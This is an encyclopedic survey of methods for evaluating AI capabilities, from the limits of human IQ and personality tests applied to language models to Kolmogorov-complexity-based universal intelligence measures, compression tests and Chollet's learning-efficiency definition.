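# Evaluation methods for AI capabilities that human-oriented tests do not capture

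## What tests made for people measure, and what they miss

Capability evaluation is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies what AI systems can do. Much of it borrows tests that psychologists and educators wrote for people, such as school exams, IQ tests and personality questionnaires. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on the language model GPT-4 included a table comparing the model's results on three American admission tests, the SAT, GRE and LSAT, with the score distributions of human candidates. Meta and Anthropic published similar tables for Llama 3 and Claude 3.

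The makers of human-oriented tests design the items, scoring and interpretation for people and calibrate them on people. The scores get their meaning from that population, so the meaning of a machine's score is less certain than a person's. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore proposed measures that don't depend on a human population. Some start from a mathematical definition of intelligence. Others follow François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Still others rate what each task demands or look for abilities that only machines have.

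### How a test for people comes about

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use the Big Five Inventory-2, a questionnaire of 60 statements that scores five personality traits, to trace how psychologists build a test. Psychologists start with a construct, which is a trait or ability that the test should measure but nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion. They write items that they expect to vary with the construct in a specific group, here English-speaking adults between 18 and 89. After a sample of that group completes the draft, the psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical procedure that looks for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among the answers, to check whether the items for each trait vary together. They replace weak items and repeat the process, holding back some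 data so that the final selection doesn't merely fit the quirks of one sample.

A score is informative about an individual only after this calibration, and it is useful mostly for prediction. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report from the psychological literature that people's cognitive ability predicts their school grades, and that their personality scores predict health, job satisfaction and criminal activity.

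Exams go through a similar process. Roschelle's *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams* describes the usual method, item response theory. Exam makers try out a large bank of questions on a sample of students, estimate how well each question separates weaker students from stronger ones, and discard those that don't. The important consequence for machines is that this removes questions that everybody answers correctly and questions that everybody gets wrong. The finished exam covers the range in which people differ and very little outside it.

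### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues write the link between a trait and an answer as a simple equation:

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

X_i is the answer to item i, and ξ is the person's true level of the trait. The intercept α_i is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε_i is noise. The factor loading λ_i is how much the answer changes with the trait, and it equals the covariance of X_i and ξ divided by the variance of ξ. If the loading is near zero, the answer provides almost no information about the trait, even if the test-taker gives it confidently.

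Measurement invariance is the property that a test relates to its construct in the same way in every group. Sühr and colleagues take the formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith, who published it in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of answers and g is membership of a group. The equation means that among people with the same trait level, the distribution of answers doesn't depend on the group. For example, a man and a woman who are equally extraverted should have the same chances of giving each answer. If they don't, a difference between the average scores of men and women might come from the questionnaire rather than from extraversion.

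Researchers check for this in three steps, described in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Configural invariance requires that the items group into the same factors, metric invariance that the loadings also match, and scalar invariance that the intercepts match too. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), comparing group averages requires scalar invariance, the strictest of the three, or its equivalent for ranked answer options. A claim such as "this model is more agreeable than the average adult" therefore requires a check that few people who make such claims would think to do.

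For example, Sühr and colleagues examined one item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect only open-mindedness. They compared the published loadings from 470 people with loadings they estimated from GPT-4.

| Trait | Loading in people | Loading in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | .60 | .25 |
| Conscientiousness | .04 | −.21 |
| Extraversion | .09 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | −.03 | −.03 |
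| Neuroticism | .22 | .24 |

They treat a loading of .3 or more as high. The item loads highly on only the intended trait when people answer it, and on no trait when GPT-4 does. Squaring the item's loading on the intended trait gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

The comparison works better as an illustration than as proof. GPT-4 filled in the questionnaire 100 times, with some randomness in its word choice, and the researchers had to drop 18 items on which it gave the same answer every time. The human figures describe differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures describe random variation in a single system, and it would be surprising if that variation had the structure of human personality. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating one model as a population is disputable. They add that invariance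 still failed when they produced the variation in other ways, by instructing the model to answer as various personas or by setting its first answer at random.

Other studies mostly agree. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test of three models on the same inventory, in which the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, an effect of up to 1.5 scale points. Their answers also lacked the five-trait structure, even where the standard index of internal consistency was acceptable. In the audit of 37 models, the models' answers failed to distinguish an average of 67% of the pairs of subscales that should measure different things. Human answers also failed to distinguish 4 of 12 pairs.

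*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) provides a counter-example. It covers models that received data about real people and then answered the Big Five inventory in their place. Two of the four models, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b, matched the human grouping of items under most of the conditions tried. This match is called configural invariance, the weakest kind of measurement invariance. It shows that a model can reproduce the pattern of other people's personalities, but not that the model has a personality of its own.

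Checking whether scores predict behaviour is more telling, since that is their purpose. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, treated each model as an individual, and compared the scores with behaviour on related tasks. The ranking by test score did not match the ranking by behaviour, and for sexism and racism the two ran in opposite directions, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) stresses. The tests were moderately reliable, in that rewording them changed the scores little, but whatever they measured did not predict how the models would behave.

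### Four ways to go wrong

A test made for people can fail in four ways when used on a machine. The score may reflect something different in a machine than in a person. The scale may stop where human ability stops. The test may leave out abilities so common among people that examiners don't check for them, and it may have no items for abilities that people lack.

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the classic case of a misleading test score. A Perl program of about 960 lines averaged 96.27 over twelve IQ tests, where the average person should score about 100. The program identified each question's type from keywords, such as "number" together with "sequence" for a number series, and then applied a fixed rule for that type. For a number series, it checked for patterns such as a constant step, a constant factor or the Fibonacci rule. For word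 fragments, it searched a list of some 25,000 words. It could not handle matrices, pictures, directions or odd-one-out questions.

The figure somewhat overstates the program's performance. Its developers reformatted most questions by hand, and when the program couldn't take a question with n answer options as input, they gave it 1/n of a point, the expected score from guessing. Its results also varied widely, from 112.5 on one test to 59 on another. Still, it scored above 100 on eight of the twelve tests, though nobody would call it intelligent. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the program as a quarter of a semester's work by a third-year undergraduate, meant to show that conventional IQ tests don't suit machines.

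Number series work much better as a test for people because people who are good at them tend to be good at many other things. This is an empirical finding about people and is not guaranteed to hold for anything else. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that IQ tests depend on the hidden assumption that the test-taker is more than a collection of special-purpose algorithms for IQ questions, which is true of any human but may not be true of a computer. Psychologists also treat fast processing as a sign of high ability, but among language models, as Wang and colleagues point out, the smaller ones are usually faster, and they are not generally considered the most capable.

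A model can get a human-like average on a personality questionnaire just by agreeing with every statement. Questionnaires balance statements that indicate a trait with statements that indicate its opposite, and scorers reverse the answers to the second kind. On a five-point scale, a model that always answers "agree" gets a 4 on the first kind and, after the reversal, a 2 on the second, for an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Sühr and colleagues therefore give little weight to findings that a model's average profile is "human-like".

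Sanghi and Dowe thought IQ tests were so easy to automate because giving one takes hardly any intelligence. The examiner reads out questions with known answers, whatever the replies. This is a static test, in which nothing the test-taker does changes what comes next. The judge in Alan Turing's imitation game, who has to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, can follow up a suspicious reply and would soon expose a program that only matches keywords. In an interactive test, the system must act to obtain information and reach a goal. Researchers call an AI system that chooses actions over many steps an agent. Its environment is the simulated or real setting that it acts in and that responds to its actions.

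The human ceiling is easiest to see in the scoring scheme from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The scheme scores ten broad abilities at up to 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5 already had the full 10% in mathematics, so a model that is better at mathematics can't score higher there. AI has since contributed formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of recent gains. The scale can't register this progress. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately capped the scale at human level because they wanted to define only human-level AI.

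Percentiles have the same limit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that rates a system on each of ten mental faculties by the share of people it outperforms. This requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues want that group to be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. If a system outperforms everyone in the sample, its percentile can't show by how much.

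Tests made for people also leave out abilities that everyone has. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Ernest Davis observes that exam writers take basic common sense for granted and so never test it. Davis gives the example of a program that could answer a New York school exam question about what happens to the particles when a block of iron melts, but might not be able to say whether a watermelon can be folded. No exam rewards the answer "I don't know" either, although knowing when to give it matters a great deal at work. Davis wrote in the period of GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020, and the examples have aged, but exams still leave these abilities untested. Bar examiners, for instance, have had little reason to check whether a candidate invents precedents, and after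 models had passed the bar exam, a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

Kelly and colleagues built a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts to measure abilities that tests made for people miss. The prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. But when a group counted as solved only if a model got all four variants right four times each, these five solved an average of 85.8% of the groups. Across the 18 models in the study, nearly three quarters of wrong answers involved visual perception.

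Four people attempted the original version of each task with only pen and paper, and on the tasks that made it into the benchmark, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. The best models beat that on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only tasks that at least one model had failed and at least three of the four people had solved. The drop to 85.8% is good evidence that models are unreliable on simple tasks, but it doesn't establish that people would do better under the same rule, because nobody asked them to do sixteen in a row.

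Abilities that no person has are harder to illustrate because human tests don't include them. Davis lists some that computers have always had: very fast calculation, a large and reliable memory, and the ability to copy what one machine holds to another in seconds at almost no cost. Exam questions may happen to reward the first two, but no exam tests the third. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that AI systems will turn out to have cognitive processes that humans don't, but their framework leaves these out because it is based on human cognition. Extending a human scale can address the ceiling problem, since a chess rating higher than any human's still measures chess, but it can't capture an ability the scale never measured.

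Some of these abilities come less from the model than from its harness, the software that supplies the model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting the model with the harness's contribution is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They would still test the whole system, though doing so has its own complications.

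### The case for human tests

In the same year as the Perl program, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) defended intelligence tests in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, proposing to define the field's goal as success on them and arguing that many are much richer than critics suppose. They defined intelligence as doing very well on every recognised intelligence test that psychologists have validated for people. A program that scores 112.5 on one test and 59 on another therefore doesn't qualify. They later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability. Legg and Hutter's objection that a machine could be a bundle of tricks also loses force as the list of tests grows, because a bundle large enough to excel at everything on a long and varied list would have some use outside it.

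In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman made a related offer to have the editors of the journal *Intelligence* put together a new battery of tests and give IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson an actual IQ score. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that human IQ tests were better than anything AI research had produced for itself. But they doubted the battery because, to stay ahead of programs like the one from Monash, the editors would have to pick items that current machines fail, and pick new ones every year. The battery would then work like a CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, and would measure whether the test-taker is human instead of how intelligent it is. Humanity's First Exam is open to a milder version of this complaint, since its makers kept only tasks that some model had failed.

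Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which is based on more than a century of factor analysis of human test results. They argue that it is the best available map of the only general intelligence anyone has studied. Using it revealed a gap that exam scores had hidden: GPT-5 got 0% for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from new experience. Bar exams don't check for this capacity because nearly every adult has it. A taxonomy of human abilities can thus fill one of the gaps that human exams leave, but it cannot by itself establish what the scores mean. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, standardised procedures make a result repeatable without showing that the adapted items measure the same property in a machine. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, the human taxonomy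 can serve as a checklist that keeps a set of tests varied, whether or not machine abilities are related to one another as human ones are. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against relying on the total, since a system could reach 90% and still have a form of amnesia.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks without claiming that they measure traits. He holds that they have driven progress in machine learning because they rank models reliably, and ranking doesn't require anyone to say what the score measures. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks from scratch, the accuracy figures changed but the order of the models stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this but add that the order is stable only among models with the same training data, and that later work has found cases in which results on the old and new test sets are unrelated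 or even reversed. People and language models don't share training data in any sense, so a ranking that puts a model above or below "humans" on one task may not hold on another. A reliable ranking is probably all a developer needs to choose between two similar models, but it is of little help to someone who wants to know what a system will do on a task outside the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues recommend applying the methods of psychological testing to machines without the items written for people. They cite a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three underlying abilities: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. But choosing a sample of machines is a problem. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that there is no normative population of machines and that talk of an average machine is ridiculous. One public leaderboard listed more than 4,500 models, but many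 of them descend from the same few originals, as Sühr and colleagues note, and the collection changes within months. A programmer can also write a machine that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones, so a difficulty level derived from the machines that took the test may not hold for the next one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that an item's difficulty has to be calculated mathematically from the item itself, before any human or machine attempts it.

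## Scores derived from a mathematical definition of intelligence

To calculate an item's difficulty before anyone attempts it, a test maker needs a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on people. One candidate, known to computer scientists since the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that produces the item. Since the late 1990s, a small group of researchers has used this idea to grade puzzles and later to define intelligence.

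### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, p is a program, l(p) is its length, and U is the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs p. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it with a loop. A long record of coin flips almost certainly has a high K, because there are far more such records than short programs to print them.

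K depends on the reference machine. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator, however long the string is. Mathematicians call this result the invariance theorem. It is much less useful for short strings than for long ones, because the translator may be longer than the programs being compared.

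No algorithm can compute K in general, because some short programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Every working test in this tradition therefore uses a substitute for K.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They used Kolmogorov complexity (K) to turn this definition into a number.

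They describe this as a loop in which the agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns the reward differs between environments. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and gets a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

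For the "wide range", Legg and Hutter take every environment that a computer can simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Each environment gets a weight that halves with every additional bit of complexity:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

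The definition ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a low score, and so does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a tiny weight. A basic learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both, and looking ahead raises the score further. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward keeps resting, apart from occasional random moves, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by 2^(−K), and picks the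 action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K exactly.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests already rely on it. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is "add two", but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, and no examiner would accept 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Yet the definition needs weights, and not only because of the problem of infinity. Under the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter answer critics who cite this theorem by pointing out that their weights are unequal.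 Some environments must therefore count more than others, and the dispute is about whether those should be the ones with short programs. They should be if the environments that an agent will face tend to have short programs, which is an empirical claim.

The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. An impossibly large table of ready-made answers would get the highest score, and Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about what an agent can do. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. Learning speed does affect the score indirectly, since an agent that needs less experience starts collecting rewards sooner. Chollet's rival definition equates intelligence with this efficiency in learning from experience.

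### The dependence on a reference machine

The choice of machine is a serious problem, as a small example shows. Suppose there are only two environments and two agents, A and B.

| | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 bits | 5 bits | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Environment 2 | 5 bits | 2 bits | 1.0 | 0 |

A 2-bit program has a weight of 2^(−2), or 0.25, and a 5-bit program has a weight of 2^(−5), or about 0.03. On machine 1, A scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1.0, or about 0.16, and B scores 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.03 × 0, or 0.25, so B counts as more intelligent. On machine 2 the weights are swapped, so A scores about 0.27 and B about 0.03, which puts A far ahead even though neither agent has changed.

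The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this. It limits the change in K to a fixed number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. A change of three bits was enough here to divide one environment's weight by eight and multiply the other's by eight.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a suitable choice of machine can give AIXI a score close to zero. The proof constructs an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. It then assigns this environment nearly all the weight. If that weight is 99%, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

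For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that yields zero reward forever after any departure from that agent's behaviour. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Pure prediction doesn't have this problem, because a predictor with a bad starting assumption makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers. But an agent that expects permanent punishment for trying something new may never try it, and so never learn that the expectation was wrong.

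Defenders of the measure reply that such machines are contrived and that a natural one would behave well, but "natural" is hard to define. One could require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The requirement also isn't very strict. Leike and Hutter consider a machine that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule for as long as the expected reward from following it is more than 1% of the maximum. They calculate that the translator in one direction needs at most 7 bits. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the rule, but this is short for a rule such as "do nothing". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, and found that the calculation has no stable solution.

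Legg and Hutter acknowledged from the start that scores depend on the choice of machine, but they expected this to matter little for highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out all environments below a certain complexity, where the choice of machine matters most. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to set the threshold, that weak agents need easy environments to get any score, and that complex environments take longer to test.

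The 2015 proofs concern worst cases, so they don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real systems differently. They do show that Υ is not an absolute quantity, like mass, that a system has regardless of who measures it. At best, Υ is a family of scores, one for each reference machine, and experiments would have to measure how much those scores differ in practice.

### Turning the definition into a test

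The oldest working test of this kind is older than Υ. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, but a computer generates them and calculates how hard they are. In place of K it uses a measure by the mathematician Leonid Levin:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log time(p, x) }

The Levin complexity (Kt) of a string is the smallest sum of length and logarithm of running time among the programs that output it. The sum is infinite for a program that runs forever, so a computer can find the minimum by trying programs in increasing order of that sum.

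The test includes only series whose simplest explanation covers every letter and has no alternative of similar complexity. This ensures that each item has one defensible answer and makes that answer less dependent on the reference machine. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a sequence that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that skips every second letter. People's results on the test correlated strongly with their results on a conventional IQ test.

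That correlation supports the claim that calculated complexity matches what people find hard, but it doesn't make the C-test valid for machines. Specialised rules like those of the Perl program can do well on such series, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test covers perhaps only a part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter mainly object that the test is static. A test-taker never has to explore, plan or deal with the consequences of an action, and they write that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

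Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore set out to build an interactive test, and they found that they could not simply draw environments at random according to Legg and Hutter's weights. By their estimate, the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the total weight. An agent that handles every environment up to 20 bits but none above that would outscore one that does reasonably well in all of them. A high K also doesn't guarantee that an environment is difficult. An environment may contain a complicated region that an agent can reach only through one exact sequence of actions, so nearly every agent will experience the environment as simple. Many other environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't be used to assess it.

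Their remedy changes the definition in several places:

- The test uses only environments in which the agent can always still influence its reward. From any point, at least two sequences of actions, no longer than a set limit, must lead to different totals. A wrong door may close behind the agent for good, but what it does on the other side still has to count.
- The rewards are balanced, so that an agent acting at random can expect a score of zero.
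- Each environment has a limited number of rounds. Its complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of the longest time that it takes to respond, which excludes environments that would keep the agent waiting for years.
- The difficulty adapts to the agent's level, as in computerised exams for people, so that the test doesn't waste time on environments that are far too easy or too hard.

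They call the result an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. One version also accounts for the agent's speed. In principle, the same procedure would work for a slow animal and a fast program. Hernández-Orallo later extended this idea into universal psychometrics, which gave rise to the scales that rate what a task demands.

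Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) samples environments by generating programs from random bits. The chance of generating a particular program halves with each additional bit in its length, so shorter programs come up more often in the proportions that the weights require, and nobody has to calculate K. The AIQ is the average reward over the sampled environments.

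The reference machine is BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random value. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. The computer generates a random BF program, deletes pointless code such as a step right followed by a step left, and discards programs that lack the instructions to read or write.
2. In each round it places the agent's recent actions on the program's input tape and runs the program. The first symbol of output is the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next is the observation.
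3. If the program exceeds 1,000 computation steps in a round, the computer discards it as if it ran forever.
4. It runs every program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

Legg and Veness ran most of their agents through 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked as they had expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, one that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its advantage, apparently because its detailed model of the environment takes longer to learn. The AIQ thus depends on how long each agent has to learn, whereas in the formula for Υ the environments determine that time.

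This experiment is the best evidence against the pessimistic reading of the reference-machine problem, but it is limited. The ranking held when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation, but these were small changes to one machine. They call the result "one data point" and take some hope from the fact that BF was the first and only machine they tried. They also say that a machine like the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments made of lists, and one like Prolog to environments with logical rules. For agents that have to work in the real world, they suggest that the best complex machine would have short programs for describing worlds like ours, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Such a machine would be much harder to build, and designing it would again require judgement about which tasks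 matter.

### People against a simple learning program

A score meant to apply to any agent should also work for people. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the anytime test to 20 people and to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation and mostly picks the action with the best entry.

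Each environment was a set of connected cells. Two objects called Good and Evil moved through the cells in the same repeating pattern, Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent wasn't told which was which and had to work out where Good would go next. A test had seven environments, ranging from 3 cells with 20 moves to 9 cells with 80 moves, with 350 moves in total. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols (no skull for Evil, for example), and the program received the same information as data.

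Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant, though with 20 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The people were researchers, teaching staff and doctoral students at a university, while Q-learning is a short, decades-old algorithm that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues "do not consider" very intelligent. A test of general intelligence should therefore have shown the people far ahead.

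The set-up explains some of the result. The researchers had tuned Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, while the people had no such preparation. Insa Cabrera (2011) reports in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* that most of them wrote in a questionnaire that they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until halfway through, and that the colours of the cells had distracted them. People also carried habits from one exercise to the next, whereas the program started afresh.

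Insa-Cabrera and colleagues nevertheless mainly blame the choice of environments. Sampling that favours short programs produces environments with simple, repetitive patterns and almost nothing that reacts to the agent. People are good at building on earlier knowledge and at dealing with others, but these environments rewarded neither skill. A related experiment in Insa Cabrera's thesis supports this explanation. Q-learning did worse when several agents shared an environment, because the other agents' positions multiplied the number of situations in its table, even though those agents didn't affect its rewards. The team recommended environments that reward social ability and the gradual accumulation of knowledge.

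Legg and Veness instead suspect that simple random structures like the test's cells and patterns suit algorithms better than people. The cells and patterns did not come from random programs on a general-purpose machine, so in their view the test differs too much from Υ for its results to be evidence against Υ.

One could also accept the result. Four years earlier, Legg and Hutter had noted that much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from the human senses, and had wondered whether people might have no more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. A low human score is not an error under the definition, so anyone who rejects it must already have a view about who is more intelligent that doesn't come from the mathematics. Legg and Veness relied on the same kind of judgement when they cited the agents' ranking in the expected order as support for the AIQ. So far,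 people have used their intuitions to decide whether to trust tests derived from the formula, even though the formula itself makes no reference to people.

### Compression as a test

Compression tests leave out the environments and keep only the search for short descriptions. They rely on the equivalence of compression and prediction. If a model assigns probability p to the next letter of a text, a program can store that letter in about −log₂ p bits. A letter with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3, so a model that predicts better produces a smaller file.

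In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a replacement for the Turing test. A program that could compress human dialogue extremely well would have to predict which replies are likely at each point, which it would also have to do to pass as human. Unlike a judge's verdict, the result is a number that anyone can check. According to Legg and Hutter's survey, the best compressors in 2007 needed about 1.5 bits per letter of English, while people, who can draw on their knowledge of the world, needed about 1. The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, applied the idea to a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia.

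Legg and Hutter object to compression as a test of intelligence because a good compressor may be hard to adapt to other tasks, and because a young child knows a great deal about how to act in the world that is of little use for compressing an encyclopedia. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report a broader dispute about whether intelligence is all prediction and compression. Critics point out that some people who excel at only a few abilities are still considered intelligent. Defenders answer that finding patterns already requires memory, to store and match observations, and deduction, to check whether an explanation is consistent.

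*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) applies the approach to language models that write code. The model gets a sequence of data and has to write a short program that reproduces it, so the program is the compressed file. This is closer to the definition of K than text compression is, because the model must state the pattern explicitly instead of assigning probabilities. The data include real audio, text and DNA, as well as artificial sequences made by running random programs in a small purpose-built language. For an artificial sequence, the program that generated it gives an upper limit on its complexity. For real data, nobody knows the shortest program, so a score shows how well a model did against other methods but not how far it was from the optimum.

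GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, did very poorly on the test. On the artificial sequences, models the researchers had trained on such pairs of programs and data compressed better than existing methods. One of these models, SeqCoder-8B, is much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Training on the right kind of sequence may therefore raise the score more than general ability does, which is a reason for caution about calling the test a measure of intelligence. The results of GPT-4o and Llama are also a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would perform, since those models are far better at programming.

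SuperARC, which Hector Zenil's group proposed in the same year, also ties intelligence to compression and to weighting explanations by program length. The group objects to using ordinary file compressors such as gzip as a substitute for K, because they detect little beyond statistical repetition. For example, a short program can print any number of digits of π, but gzip finds no pattern in them and treats them much like random digits. The objection also applies to the work of Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who used such a compressor to estimate the complexity of their environments. Rewards fell as estimated complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people, so the estimate captured something about difficulty, but more for the algorithm than for the people.

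## Measuring how efficiently a system learns something new

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't account for how an agent acquired its skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a measure of intelligence must do so. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things in the same way. The same reasoning fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the strategy, or it may have practised on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet wrote that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, experimenters can give a system as much skill as they like, which hides how well it copes with anything new.

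Chollet agrees with critics of AI that playing good checkers doesn't make a program intelligent. He thinks the program is a product of the intelligence researchers used to write it. Supporters of AI complain that these critics move the goalposts by deciding that checkers doesn't take thought as soon as a machine plays it well. Chollet doesn't object to testing a skill when that skill is all anyone wants from the system, but such a test is a poor guide to how the system will handle a task its makers didn't plan for.

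### Skill relative to priors and experience

In simplified form, Chollet's formula for intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope, so a score always refers to some range, such as the tasks that people can learn. The value of the skill is a weight that lets some tasks matter more than others. The other terms are:

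- Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the training examples don't give away. It is zero if the simplest program that fits the examples also passes the test, and close to one if that program is almost no help.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts to learn.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system takes in while learning. Data that repeats what it already knows doesn't count.

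Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs only 0.15, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.15) = 2. An ordinary benchmark would give them equal scores. The full formula also averages over the courses of training that could bring a system to the required skill.

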